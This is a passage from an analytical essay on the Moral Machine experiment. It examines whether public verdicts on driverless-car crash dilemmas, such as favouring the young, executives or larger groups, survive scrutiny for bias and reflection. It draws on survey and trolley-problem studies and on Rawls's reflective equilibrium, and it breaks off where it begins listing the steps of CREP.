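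The gap has several possible explanations besides hidden contempt for homeless people. As with gender, some visitors might have chosen by status only because the site insists on an answer. Others may have been embarrassed to set the slider where they wanted it. Some may have taken "executive" as a sign that other people depended on the victim. Wilkinson, Zohny and colleagues (2020), in *Which factors should be included in triage?*, asked 763 people in the UK which of two Covid patients should get the only ventilator, with a coin toss as a third option. They found that 80% chose a patient with three young children over one with no dependants, and 63% chose a healthcare worker over someone in a less essential job. Whichever explanation is right, a lawmaker could not tell people that they want cars to favour executives.

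### Inequality and the status preference

The preference for executives was stronger in countries with more economic inequality. Awad and colleagues offer two explanations. People who encounter inequality every day may absorb it into their moral preferences, or a society's attitude to equality may influence both how much inequality it tolerates and how its members answer on the site.

If daily experience of inequality shapes the verdicts, a car programmed from them would add to an existing disadvantage. Homeless people would be at greatest risk from cars in the countries that already treat them worst, because that treatment shaped the verdicts. If attitudes to equality explain both the inequality and the verdicts, the verdicts are closer to an expression of a society's values, and a defender of national differences could say that each country is entitled to its own. But neither explanation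 is a reason to think that an executive has a better claim to survive than a homeless person.

Inequality is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the correlation of 0.41 accounts for only about a sixth of the variation in how countries rank.

### Race and disability

The Moral Machine did not include race in its scenarios. Bigman and Gray imagine a version that did, forcing visitors to choose between black and white people. The pooled answers might well reveal a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wants cars that discriminate by race. Bigman and Gray argue that the same reasoning applies to the features the site did include, such as gender, age and status.

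The designers chose to leave race out before they collected any data. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, point out that this is itself an ethical decision. It also makes the data a less accurate record of a culture by omitting a bias the culture may have. The decision was surely right, but anyone who makes it has accepted that some preferences should not count, however many people hold them, and then has to explain why the site should test preferences about status and gender.

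Whether a bias would appear is an empirical question. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* (Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane, 2021) cites smaller studies of trolley dilemmas in which many people favoured compatriots over foreigners, and some discriminated by race, class or disability. The British ventilator survey included a question about race as a control, and 66% of participants tossed a coin, 18% chose the white British patient and 16% chose the patient of Black Caribbean background. Chance could easily account for the two-point difference. This result is mildly reassuring about what people say when they can decline to choose, but it doesn't show what the 66% would have done without the coin.

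There is more evidence of unequal treatment on disability. In *The Intensive Care Lifeboat* (2016), Arora, Savulescu and colleagues asked 109 people, mostly Americans, which of two critically ill newborns should get the only intensive care bed. When one infant would have a moderate disability and the other a severe one, 80% chose the infant with the moderate disability, 16% tossed a coin and 5% chose the other. A majority favoured the less disabled infant in every such comparison, including one between a mild disability and none. Savulescu and colleagues later wrote that people "always" put the non-disabled first, which is true of the majority in each comparison but not of every respondent.

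The British survey found a weaker tendency. In one comparison, 74% of participants chose a patient with no disability over one with a profound learning disability. In the other three, about as many people tossed a coin as chose the less disabled patient, and between 11% and 19% chose the more disabled one.

Not everyone considers this ranking a prejudice. In *Disability, discrimination and death*, Wilkinson and Savulescu (2014) argue that predicted disability can be relevant to rationing, both directly and through its effect on factors such as the chance of survival. If the public ranks disabled people's lives lower because it believes they have less well-being, the case for the ranking depends on whether that belief is true. Savulescu and colleagues cite evidence that most people, including doctors, are poor at predicting how they would feel if they were disabled, and that disabled people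 often report high satisfaction with their lives. They think the belief may still be true of some conditions, such as permanent unconsciousness.

### Harris's objection

The philosopher John Harris thinks that the whole exercise is worthless. In *The Immoral Machine* (Harris, 2019), he reconstructs the team's argument in four steps:

1. Find out what the public would prefer to happen in a crash.
2. Claim that these preferences have popular acceptance, and persuade owners and manufacturers that the cars have the best solutions.
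3. Treat the public's agreement as a moral licence.
4. Conclude that it is permissible to program cars to spare or condemn people outside them.

Harris rejects all four steps, and calls the idea that citizens or companies might decide such matters by preference "outrageous in the extreme". His strongest argument is that the pedestrian whom the car kills has not consented to die, and millions of strangers cannot consent on her behalf. He cites an English case from 1884 in which a court convicted two shipwrecked sailors of murder for killing and eating their cabin boy, although they did it to save themselves and a third man. In another case, in 2000, judges allowed surgeons to separate conjoined twins, knowing that the weaker twin would die. They did so only after hearing extensive medical evidence, and they limited the ruling to that case. Making 13 choices on a website does look frivolous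 compared with that process.

Paulo and colleagues answer that law is open to change, and that a democratic legislature may let public preferences influence the law as long as it respects constitutional rights. They also distinguish an individual's decision in an emergency from a general rule that lawmakers write in advance. This distinction fits the sailors better than the twins, whose case the courts considered at length. But it weakens the argument from consent. Nobody consents individually to the speed limit either, and a higher limit predictably kills more pedestrians. If a car can save one of two people and the law forbids it to choose, both may die without having consented.

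Harris also compares the project to settling whether the world is flat by asking people which answer they would prefer. The comparison is unfair, because the site asked what the car *should* do. Many visitors presumably gave their opinion about what was right, and an opinion, unlike a wish, can be evidence. The third step of his reconstruction also goes beyond what the team wrote. Awad and colleagues state that public preferences should not necessarily be the main arbiter of policy, although their bolder passages gave Harris some reason to read them as he did.

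### From what people prefer to what is right

Even a perfectly conducted survey would face a logical objection. Kim and colleagues start from the principle that purely factual premises cannot validly establish what anyone ought to do. "Few people are honest, therefore dishonesty is ethical" is obviously a bad argument. "Most visitors would spare the young, therefore cars should spare the young" has the same form and looks better only because its conclusion is more attractive.

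A defender could add the premise that machines ought to reflect the preferences we observe in people. The argument would then be valid, but the new premise is false, since people cheat, and whole societies have approved of slavery. Designers might remove the bad preferences first, but they would be using their own principles to decide which ones are bad, and they would need to state and defend those principles. *Machine Ethics*, an article that raises a similar objection, asks how parents would react if a government told schools to teach children to imitate the majority.

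Another possible premise comes from utilitarianism, which holds that the right action produces the most well-being. Some researchers infer a "utility" for each type of victim from visitors' choices, and adding these up sounds like what utilitarians recommend. Kim and colleagues reply that these utilities measure only what people prefer. A visitor who saves the executive gains nothing from it and may have chosen out of prejudice.

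*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) goes further and calls it a category mistake to use dilemmas as a benchmark for machines, because philosophers invented them for a different purpose. The trolley cases don't specify correct answers, and collecting 40 million responses does not establish them.

The logical objection defeats any argument that goes straight from the verdicts to a rule. But two weaker premises could connect them:

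- If many people judge that something is right, and no bias explains why, that is some reason to believe it is right.
- A government has some reason to choose rules that the people living under them can accept.

Both are claims about what we ought to believe or do, so an argument that includes either one does not derive an "ought" from facts alone. The two claims treat the verdicts as different kinds of evidence. A prejudice that everyone shares makes the verdicts worthless as evidence of what is right, but they might still be accurate evidence of what people will accept, because the same prejudice affects how people react.

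### What people will accept

Awad and colleagues argue mainly from public acceptance, because driverless cars can't save lives if people refuse to use them. They predict a strong backlash when a driverless car sacrifices children, and say a government that gives children no special status should prepare to explain why. That advice holds whether or not children deserve special status.

Savulescu and colleagues add an argument from democratic legitimacy. In a democracy, the public should help shape the rules it lives under, and matching public preferences counts in a policy's favour, though other reasons can outweigh it. This is a good argument for consulting people, but it lends only modest support to the Moral Machine, because the site's visitors were self-selected and were not taking part in a legislative process.

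John Stuart Mill warned of a "tyranny of the majority" in which society can impose its prevailing opinions and feelings on dissenters, even without legal penalties. With driverless cars, the majority's preference would determine who dies. Averaging people's preferences would not fully protect a minority. Feffer and colleagues showed that a minority gets its way less often under averaging than its share of the population would suggest.

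Paulo and colleagues think the danger depends on whom the vote is about. If 70% of a population is elderly and it votes to spare the elderly, the result is hardly impartial. They see a legitimate role for the majority on questions that don't divide people into winners and losers in advance, such as whether to save five strangers or one, since the alternative is a tyranny of the few. The Moral Machine's preference for saving more lives does well on this test, but its preference for saving the young does badly because most of its visitors seem to have been young.

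Seeking public acceptance is also no reason to follow the status verdicts. The slider responses suggest that visitors would be unhappy with a car that acted on those verdicts. If so, programming a car that way would provoke the backlash the team hopes to avoid.

### Where intuitions come from

Savulescu and colleagues quote at length the philosopher Peter Singer, who objects to treating such verdicts as evidence of what is right. Singer thinks our intuitions about particular cases probably derive from "discarded religious systems", warped views of sex, and customs that once helped a group to survive. He concludes that it would be best to forget about these intuitions and rely on theory.

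If people would have had an intuition whether or not it was correct, having it is no evidence that it is correct. The argument therefore doesn't need to show that any verdict is wrong. Wide agreement doesn't help either, because a shared history can produce the same error everywhere. Nearly everybody once believed that women should be subordinate to men, and changing that took arguments against common intuition. Savulescu and colleagues suggest that future generations may see even our preference for humans over animals as a similar prejudice.

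But if Singer's argument disqualifies all moral intuitions, it goes too far, because moral theories rest on intuitions as well. Utilitarianism, for example, holds that everyone's happiness counts equally, and people accept that principle largely because it seems right, not because they have observed or proved it. Singer could answer that such an abstract principle is less likely to be a relic of old customs than a reaction to a man on a footbridge is. That is plausible, but it is a claim about the origins of particular intuitions, so he would have to examine them one at a time rather than dismiss them all together.

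Relying on theory also means relying on the people who write it. Theories disagree even about the classic trolley case. Utilitarians would require the bystander to flip the switch, some philosophers who believe in strict duties would forbid it, and a strict egalitarian might toss a coin to give all six people the same chance. A government could pick the theory that suited it. Savulescu and colleagues add that philosophers are an unusual group, with unusual backgrounds, and that irrelevant changes in framing affect their intuitions too. Paulo and colleagues quote Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, who found no evidence that any level of expertise reduces the influence of order and framing. This is a good reason not to treat a philosopher's immediate reaction as better than anyone else's, but philosophers may still be better at constructing or criticising an argument, which is the skill Singer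 wants to use.

Savulescu and colleagues therefore accept intuitions as evidence unless someone has traced them to a bias. They think an intuition gains support if people in many cultures share it, because a prejudice peculiar to one society could not explain the agreement. The Moral Machine results show why agreement is not enough without the condition about bias. Visitors in all 130 countries favoured executives over homeless people, yet this is the one preference that visitors rejected on the sliders.

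Prejudice in one preference doesn't disqualify the others. Nobody has explained the preference for saving five people over one as a bias against people who are alone, and it would be strange to discard it because the same visitors undervalued homeless people. But the critics are right that wide agreement on a preference doesn't prove it is unprejudiced.

### Is favouring the young a prejudice?

The condition that no bias explains an intuition is hard to apply when people disagree about what counts as a bias. A critic who calls the preference for the young ageist may just be assuming it is wrong, and a defender who calls it fairness may be assuming it is right. A test that both could accept would be better.

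Someone might spare a younger person because she has more years ahead of her, because she is more likely to survive, or because she has had less life so far and it seems unfair for her to lose the rest. Each of these may be a good reason. Someone might also do it out of fondness for children or contempt for the old. The Moral Machine cannot separate these motives, since a boy and an elderly man differ in all these respects.

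Wilkinson and colleagues came closer with their ventilator survey. They used only adult patients and told participants that the two patients had the same chance of survival and the same life expectancy. Still, 71–79% chose the younger patient when the ages were 82 and 55, 82 and 66, or 71 and 55. Fondness for children cannot explain that, and life expectancy should not either, although some participants may not have believed that an 82-year-old could expect to live as long as a 55-year-old.

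Two other results count against simple contempt for the old. When the patients were 72 and 71, 65% of participants tossed a coin. When the patient of 66 was frailer than the patient of 82, more people chose the older one (44%) than the younger (31%). These results fit a concern for how much life each person has had, weighed against other things. They don't prove that the concern is about fairness, because someone who looks down on old people might look down on them more with each decade of age.

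Self-interest is another possible bias. Wilkinson and colleagues mention an American study in which older participants favoured the young only after imagining that they themselves could be either the younger or the older patient. They also cite a German survey that found little support for using age to set priorities in healthcare, so views may differ between countries.

These tests vary the facts to find out which motive fits the choices. None of them requires assuming an answer to the moral question, so a critic and a defender of the preference could both accept the results. But at best the results show that many people care about how much life someone has already had. Whether that is a good reason to let an older person die is still a moral question.

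People disagree about whether favouring the young is fair, and collecting more verdicts would not settle the matter. Defenders of the preference can argue that everyone is young before they are old, so a rule that favours the young could treat each person the same way over a whole life, whereas a rule that favours women would disadvantage men all their lives. Opponents can reply that an 82-year-old who dies loses everything she has left, exactly as a child does. People who are already old when driverless cars arrive would also be disadvantaged by the rule without having had its protection when they were young.

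Bias is easier to identify when people reject a preference by their own standards, as they did with status, or when the preference depends on a factual mistake, as the ranking of disabled lives may. A prejudice that people hold sincerely and consistently would pass such tests. If a survey had offered a gender slider in a century when nearly everyone believed in the subordination of women, few people would have moved it to the middle. Rejecting that result requires a moral premise, such as the equal standing of men and women, and an argument for it.

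## Do people judge differently after they reflect?

Visitors to the Moral Machine never had to give a reason for a verdict or answer an objection to it. Psychologists have tested whether reflection changes such verdicts, but they have used "reflection" to mean four different things: taking more time, imagining being someone else in the dilemma, thinking about reasons, and discussing the case in a group. These may have different effects, since a person can take a long time over a verdict without considering any arguments.

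### More time

Much of this research tests the psychologist Joshua Greene's dual-process theory. According to this theory, quick emotional reactions favour moral rules such as "do not kill", while slower reasoning favours the utilitarian choice, which in these dilemmas is to save the most lives.

Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019), in *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, tested whether time to reflect changes people's judgments, using drawings adapted from the Moral Machine. In the first of their seven studies, Americans recruited online decided whether a driverless car should kill one pedestrian or its one passenger. Some had five seconds to answer and the others had 30. Of the hurried participants, 21.5% sacrificed the pedestrian, compared with 36.5% of the unhurried ones. Careless clicking cannot explain this difference, because random answers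 would have moved the hurried group's figure towards 50%, and it was further from 50% than the unhurried group's.

Each outcome in that dilemma kills one person, so participants cannot choose by comparing the number of deaths. The third study added a second passenger to the car. The table shows how many participants chose to sacrifice the pedestrian, depending on whose position they had to imagine being in. The figures for one passenger come from the second study, which was otherwise the same.

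| Imagined position | One passenger, hurried | One passenger, unhurried | Two passengers, hurried | Two passengers, unhurried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 17.0% | 24.2% | 4.3% | 60.0% |
| Passenger | 22.0% | 41.3% | 28.8% | 50.0% |
| Observer | 22.4% | 29.1% | 26.4% | 42.2% |

Adding a second passenger raised the share who would kill the pedestrian by 13 percentage points among unhurried observers and by four among hurried ones. More time seems to have made people more responsive to the number of lives, but each figure for two passengers comes from only about 48 people, and the 4.3% figure represents about two of them.

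The comparison is also flawed because the groups differed in more than the time they had been given. The survey software could not enforce the time limits, so the researchers dropped hurried participants who took more than seven seconds and unhurried ones who took less. In the first study, this removed 198 of 807 people. The exclusions removed slow deciders from one group and fast deciders from the other.

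The last study avoided this problem. In a Danish laboratory, 128 people each made 84 decisions under an enforced limit of either 5 or 60 seconds, and the researchers excluded nobody. When participants decided as observers, the hurried group sacrificed the pedestrians 38.8% of the time and the unhurried group 49.6%. The effect was in the same direction as in the first study but smaller. Each group had only about 64 people, so the result is less certain than 10,752 decisions might suggest.

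Research on other sacrificial dilemmas gives the theory little support. *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction* (Rehren, 2024) combined experiments with 14,003 participants in total. These experiments limited people's time, distracted them, tired them out or encouraged a particular style of thinking. The average effect was in the direction Greene predicted, but too small to rule out chance. *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues, 2016) reports a large experiment in which people gave utilitarian verdicts in 48.6% of dilemmas when they had to hurry and 45.3% when they had to wait.

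Some of the evidence for the theory is about how quickly people judge dilemmas rather than what they decide. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (2025) describes an experiment in which people judged dilemmas while watching a stream of digits for the number 5. The extra task slowed their utilitarian answers. Utilitarian answers can also be quick. In *Moral Decision Making*, Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2021) report that people who received a full account of what each action would do chose to save five lives more often, and those who made that choice decided fastest. Some judgments that look intuitive may instead come from an incomplete understanding of the dilemma.

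More time therefore does not reliably change how people judge sacrificial dilemmas in general. Frank and colleagues' result may apply only to road dilemmas. Americans learn as children that drivers must not hit pedestrians, and it may take more than five seconds to weigh that rule against the lives of the people in the car.

### Someone else's position

The Danish participants tended to protect whoever they imagined themselves to be. Without time pressure, they sacrificed the pedestrians 43% of the time when they imagined being a pedestrian and 58% when they imagined being a passenger, a gap of 15 points. Under time pressure, the gap was 23 points.

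The tendency has limits. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* points out that most of the people Frank and colleagues asked to imagine being the passenger still chose to sacrifice the passenger. This held for the American studies combined but not for the Danish one.

The Moral Machine asked visitors to judge as outside observers, but an observer who drives often may lean towards the passengers without noticing. In the online studies, observers answered almost exactly like people who imagined being the passenger. Frank and colleagues suspect that this is because most of their participants used cars often. The evidence is mixed, though, because the Danish observers fell between the two other groups.

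#### The veil of ignorance

Imagining one other person's position may only replace one bias with another. John Rawls devised the veil of ignorance to exclude such biases. In his thought experiment, people choose the basic rules of their society without knowing what their wealth, health, race or sex will be. Even entirely selfish people cannot favour their own position, because they don't know what it is.

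Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, turned veil-of-ignorance reasoning into an exercise for single dilemmas. For the footbridge case, participants first imagined that they had an equal chance of being any of the six people involved. Their chance of survival would be five in six if the man was pushed and one in six if he was not. They said what they would selfishly want, then judged the ordinary version of the case. Participants who did the exercise approved of pushing more often than those who did not.

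A driverless-car experiment with 735 participants tested whether impartial reasoning leads people to more utilitarian judgments. A car could stay on course and kill nine pedestrians, or swerve into a wall and kill its passenger. One group imagined having a one in ten chance of being the passenger and a nine in ten chance of being a pedestrian. The other group imagined the reverse odds. Both then judged whether it was acceptable to program cars to minimise deaths, and the first group gave more utilitarian answers. Both groups had handled probabilities and imagined other positions, so neither activity alone can account for the difference.

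However, the reversed odds gave the second group a selfish reason to protect the passenger, which could have lowered its approval. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because other experiments in the series compared the veil exercise with no exercise and found the same shift.

The exercise can also reduce self-serving judgments about age. Huang, Bernhard and colleagues (2021), in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias*, asked Americans about a hospital's last ventilator. A 65-year-old had arrived first and a 25-year-old moments later, and whoever got the ventilator would live to 80. In the larger of two studies, with 1,256 people, the exercise raised the share who found it acceptable to give the ventilator to the younger patient from 53% to 61%.

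| Age of participant | No exercise | After the veil |
|---|---|---|
| 18–30 | 66% | 62% |
| 31–59 | 47% | 61% |
| 60 and over | 33% | 62% |

The last figure comes from only 37 people. It fell to 55% when the researchers included everyone who had failed a comprehension check, still far above the 33% for older people who had not done the exercise.

Some participants' moral answers differed from their selfish ones. Behind the veil, 77% wanted the doctor to save the younger patient, but when the same participants were then asked whether this was acceptable, only 61% said it was. At least 16% of participants therefore wanted this choice for themselves but did not accept it as right.

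Martin and colleagues object that such an exercise measures self-interest and attitudes to risk. They prefer to show participants the situation from every affected person's position, without asking them to gamble on which one they will occupy. They report that in their own research this approach removed the mismatch between what people judge to be right and what they choose. Bonnefon and colleagues' respondents showed the same kind of mismatch when they praised self-sacrificing cars but declined to buy them.

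### Reasons and arguments

A person who refuses to push the man off the footbridge may be following a rule against killing, may care little about the number of deaths, or may dislike intervening in anything. A statistical method called the CNI model separates these explanations by comparing answers to dilemmas in which the rule, the consequences and a dislike of intervening favour different choices. *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* reports that people who considered their reasons gave more weight to moral rules, which would be unexpected if reasoning mainly favoured utilitarian verdicts. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research using this model, finds the evidence on the effects of careful thinking inconsistent.

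Reasons can at least show what a verdict depends on. *All things equal* (2025) interviewed experts on driverless cars about why they had changed or kept their opinions on trolley problems. Seventeen appealed to the number of lives. One started with a choice between 1,000 lives and one, and saw no strong reason to abandon the principle when the choice was between two lives and one. Others would rather have the car hit a single person than a group because a group's movements are harder to predict. The Moral Machine would have recorded both answers as the same preference for saving more lives. But engineers can test the claim about prediction, and anyone who relied on it should change their mind if it is false.

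Philosophers are trained to consider reasons, so they should benefit from reflection if anyone does. *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy with 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Half of each group received no special instructions. The rest had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. Those told to reflect took about twice as long on the trolley cases as the others.

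Participants rated two trolley cases from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). They gave flipping the switch an average of 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it followed a case of pushing someone in front of the trolley or dropping him through a trapdoor. The share who rated flipping the switch the same as pushing was 24% when the switch came first and 45% when pushing came first.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman also gave participants a version of Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem. Among philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the wording mentioned how many people would die, and 32% when it mentioned how many would be saved. Among non-philosophers, the figures were 83% and 43%. The instructions to reflect did not measurably reduce the effect of order or wording in either group, and neither did familiarity with the problems, a stable prior opinion or claimed expertise. Among the philosophy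 professors who specialised in ethics, a sample of only 99, 26% rated the two trolley cases the same in one order and 56% in the other. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, later studies have confirmed that order affects philosophers.

Reflection changed people's verdicts. Only 39% of those told to reflect rated their two cases the same, compared with 54% of the rest, and they judged pushing and dropping more harshly. But presentation order had as much influence as before on how they distinguished between the cases.

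The results count against the idea that a website could remove framing effects by telling visitors to think carefully. They don't show that moral argument is useless, because participants had only their own arguments to consider and the delay lasted 15 seconds, while a philosopher might spend months on an article.

### Discussion with other people

Talking to others exposes people to arguments they would not have thought of, but also to pressure to agree. Keshmirian (2021), in *Moral Decisions in (and for) Groups*, tried to separate the two. Her first experiment had 73 participants in 16 groups of four or five. They read 16 scenarios in which someone broke a moral rule to benefit more people. The violations included killing, lying to raise money for people in need, and keeping quiet about the infidelity of a friend's partner.

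Participants first rated the decision in each of 16 scenarios in private. Each group then discussed half of the scenarios, for up to three minutes each, and agreed on a rating for each one. Finally, everyone rated all 16 again in private. If the discussion had persuaded people, their second private ratings should have moved towards the group's.

The groups gave more utilitarian ratings than their members had given alone, but the members' private ratings did not become more utilitarian afterward. According to the article's highlights, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Many heads are more utilitarian than one* (2021), people consented to a judgment "that they did not necessarily buy into personally". People who judged the dilemmas in groups were also less stressed afterward than those who judged alone, and Keshmirian and her co-authors concluded that being in a group makes it easier to accept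 breaking a moral rule.

That explanation fits the pattern, but it was not in the plan the researchers registered beforehand. A later study, *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups*, used a statistical model to test why groups judged differently from individuals. Groups were more sensitive to consequences, but no less concerned about moral rules and no less reluctant to act. This suggests that discussion draws attention to the outcome and does more than dull the discomfort of breaking a rule.

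Discussion can also make people less likely to favour the greater number. *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas* tested 119 people from what the researchers call an interdependent culture, in which people attach great importance to their relationships. Participants gave utilitarian verdicts 52.9% of the time when they answered intuitively, 43.7% when they deliberated and 37.0% when they discussed the cases in groups. If culture explains why these results differ from those of Keshmirian's German groups, discussion might push the Moral Machine's national averages further apart.

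Three minutes spent on the footbridge dilemma is also very different from public deliberation about driverless cars. Walker, a founder of the deliberation organisation Talk Shop, describes an exercise in which young people discussed whether to allow such cars on the road. By the end they were two to one against, because they worried about hacking, not because of whom a car might kill. A citizens' jury, in which a cross-section of the public examines a question at length, could consider both such concerns and the crash dilemmas. *Deliberating the algorithmic future* reports on a jury of Brussels residents that considered an imagined AI system for rationing electricity during a shortage. A similar jury on crashes would be a much better test of discussion than a laboratory group with a time limit.

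### Is a changed verdict a better one?

If reflection removes a bias, whatever caused the bias should influence people's verdicts less after they reflect. Researchers can check this without first deciding which verdict is right. A change of verdict is not by itself evidence of improvement, since tossing a coin would also change some verdicts.

In the ventilator study, the 33-point gap between the youngest and oldest participants disappeared under the veil. In the Danish experiment, having more time narrowed the gap between imagined passengers and imagined pedestrians a little. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's instructions to reflect did not measurably reduce the effects of order or wording. Another of Frank and colleagues' studies suggests that people can make mistakes about the facts even when they aren't rushed. Its 302 participants faced no time pressure, yet they sacrificed the passenger more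 often when he sat in what would normally be the driver's seat, even though the car drove itself and he had no more control there than in the back.

People can also use reflection to justify a verdict they have already reached. Martin and colleagues recall the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's story of a family that eats its dog after a car kills it. People say at once that this is wrong, then look for a reason, and sometimes insist that it is "just wrong" when they cannot find one. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found signs that people also adopt principles to fit their earlier verdicts. They asked participants about the doctrine of double effect, which says that using someone's death as a means is worse than causing it as a side effect. Pushing a man and dropping him through a trapdoor both use his death as a means, yet 60% of the non-philosophers who had judged the push accepted the doctrine, against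 50% of those who had judged the trapdoor. Some probably disliked the physical contact and adopted a principle that gave the same verdict. Among philosophers the difference was smaller and could be due to chance.

The third possibility is that an exercise steers people to the answer built into it. In the veil experiments, participants imagined having an equal chance of being each person involved and said what they would selfishly want. With those odds, saving five people instead of one always gives the better chance of survival. Rawls did not give his imagined choosers such odds, and he thought they would protect the worst-off. Greene, Huang and Bazerman argue in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good* that their findings support consequentialism, the family of theories that judge actions by their results. But someone who thinks it wrong to use a man's body to stop a trolley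 could reply that what matters is how he would die, and that the exercise counts only the chances of dying.

The veil prevents people from favouring themselves, but they can still value a richer or healthier life more highly, which is clearer when the exercise is applied to social status. Suppose a participant has an even chance of being an executive or a homeless person, and the car can save only one. Her chance of survival is 50% either way, but she survives with a comfortable income if the car saves the executive, so a selfish chooser would prefer that. Reasoning behind the veil would then favour saving higher-status people, the preference that visitors to the Moral Machine most often disowned on the sliders. Huang and colleagues warn against extending their results to priorities based on patients' identity, ability or socioeconomic status.

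### Which Moral Machine preferences would survive?

The preference for saving more lives is the most likely to survive reflection. It grew stronger when people in the driverless-car studies had more time, when people reasoned behind the veil of ignorance, and when Keshmirian's groups discussed their cases. *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas* is the main evidence against this, since it found that deliberation and discussion both reduced utilitarian verdicts. But it used trolley cases, in which saving more people means deliberately sacrificing someone, and people can be reluctant to do that while still caring how many die.

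Sparing the young has some support too. The ventilator study suggests that older people's resistance to it is partly self-interest, and a majority of every age group accepted it after the veil exercise. But the alternative in that study was first come, first served, and the younger patient stood to gain 55 years of life and the older one 15. The driverless-car evidence is less clear. In Denmark, participants were more likely to spare a side that included a child. In the American online studies, replacing one of two adult passengers with a child made no significant difference.

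The preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers looks fragile. It was strong among hurried participants in the first American study, weaker among unhurried ones, and absent among unhurried Danish observers. It also changed with the position people imagined themselves in. Whether the car had to swerve made no significant difference in either country, which agrees with the very small effect found in the Moral Machine experiment.

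The odds that Danish participants would sacrifice a pedestrian were 3.6 times as high if the pedestrian was jaywalking. An earlier online study had found the opposite, apparently because participants thought the red light was for the car. The Danish result shows that when people understand the picture, they strongly prefer to spare pedestrians who are crossing legally. But Frank and colleagues report it for hurried and unhurried participants together, so it doesn't show whether more time would weaken the preference.

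None of these driverless-car experiments varied the victims' gender, fitness or social status, or set people against pets. When a survey lets respondents disregard gender, fitness and status, large majorities do, but they were answering a different question, not reconsidering the original one. For status, the closest evidence to a reconsidered judgement comes from the sliders, on which visitors most often asked for equality. However, visitors set the sliders right after the game, without hearing any argument.

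## How would reflective equilibrium use the Moral Machine data?

A lawmaker who wants to base a rule on a preference needs an argument connecting the two, even if the preference survives reflection. Moral philosophers usually make such arguments by reflective equilibrium, adjusting principles and judgments about cases until they fit together. Kauppinen and Hirvelä (2022) write in *Reflective Equilibrium* that people should take their initial convictions seriously unless they have a specific reason to doubt them.

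Philosophers normally apply reflective equilibrium to one person's beliefs, so it must be adapted to handle the judgments of millions. Savulescu and colleagues proposed a version for public policy, Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP), and used the Moral Machine as their worked example. They started from an early article by John Rawls, who set a much higher standard for the judgments he used.

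### Would Rawls have accepted the verdicts?

In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), Rawls looked for a reasonable way to decide between people's competing interests. His evidence was the moral judgments that people already make, but he wanted only the considered judgments of competent judges. A competent judge has four characteristics:

- at least normal intelligence
- ordinary knowledge of the world, and knowledge of the particular facts of the case
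- reasonableness, which includes looking for reasons on both sides, keeping an open mind and allowing for one's own prejudices
- sympathetic knowledge of the interests in conflict, from experience or imagination, so that the judge weighs each interest as carefully as if it were her own

Most visitors to the Moral Machine presumably met the first requirement, and the site supplied the facts, although some probably misread the icons. The data don't show whether a visitor was reasonable or sympathetic in Rawls's sense. Few visitors were old, so most had to imagine what an elderly pedestrian stood to lose.

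Rawls then set seven conditions for the judgment itself.

| Condition | Did the verdicts meet it? |
|---|---|
| The judge will not suffer for the verdict | Yes |
| The judge has nothing immediate and personal to gain | Yes |
| The conflict of interests is real, and preferably ordinary and not too difficult | No |
| The judge has looked carefully into the facts, and everyone concerned has had a fair chance to state their side | No |
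| The judge feels certain | Unknown |
| Competent judges give the same verdict at other times and places | For some preferences |
| The judge did not reach the verdict by consciously applying ethical principles | Probably, for most visitors |

Rawls excluded hypothetical cases because he wanted problems that people know and have had a chance to think about. Hardly anyone in 2016 had lived with driverless cars. Awad and colleagues argue that people need to agree on rules for these crashes before they happen, even if they are rare. That is a good reason to want a rule, but it doesn't make anyone better at judging unfamiliar cases. Still, Rawls's condition would also exclude the trolley problem and most other thought experiments in ethics. In *Reflective equilibrium* (2017), the political theorist Alice Baderin suggests that the condition is too strict. She points out that people with no training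 in philosophy seem able to judge invented cases about what counts as knowledge, as long as the cases are concrete.

The requirement of a fair hearing is harder to set aside. A visitor who let the car kill an elderly woman saw only an icon of her. The visitor didn't hear what she would say about a rule that always sacrificed her for someone younger. A citizens' jury could hear from older pedestrians, and even a survey could show their objections next to the question.

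Stability is a matter of degree. Rawls saw no reason to trust a judgment on which competent people disagree, and gave the example of a case that a third of them decide one way, a third the other way, and a third do not know how to decide. He set no exact threshold for agreement. Visitors let the car stay on course in 53% of dilemmas, close to an even split, but spared the larger group in 70–80%, depending on the country. The site also had no "I don't know" button. If 50% of visitors favoured one outcome, 10% favoured the other, and the remaining 40% were undecided and clicked at random, the first outcome would still have received 70% of the verdicts.

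Rawls's last condition was that a judge could investigate and think for as long as she liked but could not derive her verdict from a principle, because he wanted to use the verdicts to test principles. If a utilitarian decides to save five people by applying utilitarianism, her verdict is no evidence for the theory. Most visitors to the site probably met this condition better than philosophers would have.

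Once the judgments were selected, Rawls would look for a set of principles that, applied consistently, gives the same answers case by case. The voting system that Noothigattu and colleagues built is loosely similar, since it looks for one list of weights that summarises everybody's choices. Rawls also shared their hope that individual quirks would largely cancel out over many people and many cases. But he required more of a principle than a good fit. Ordinary people had to be able to understand it, and competent judges had to accept it after open discussion. It had to help those judges with cases that had divided them, and to convince them that they were wrong when it conflicted with some of their judgments. A weight of −0.4 for each elderly man seems very unlikely to convince anyone in that way.

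### The steps of CREP

Savulescu and colleagues accept that few people who answer a survey would qualify as Rawls's competent judges. They propose to check the data instead, in a procedure with five steps:

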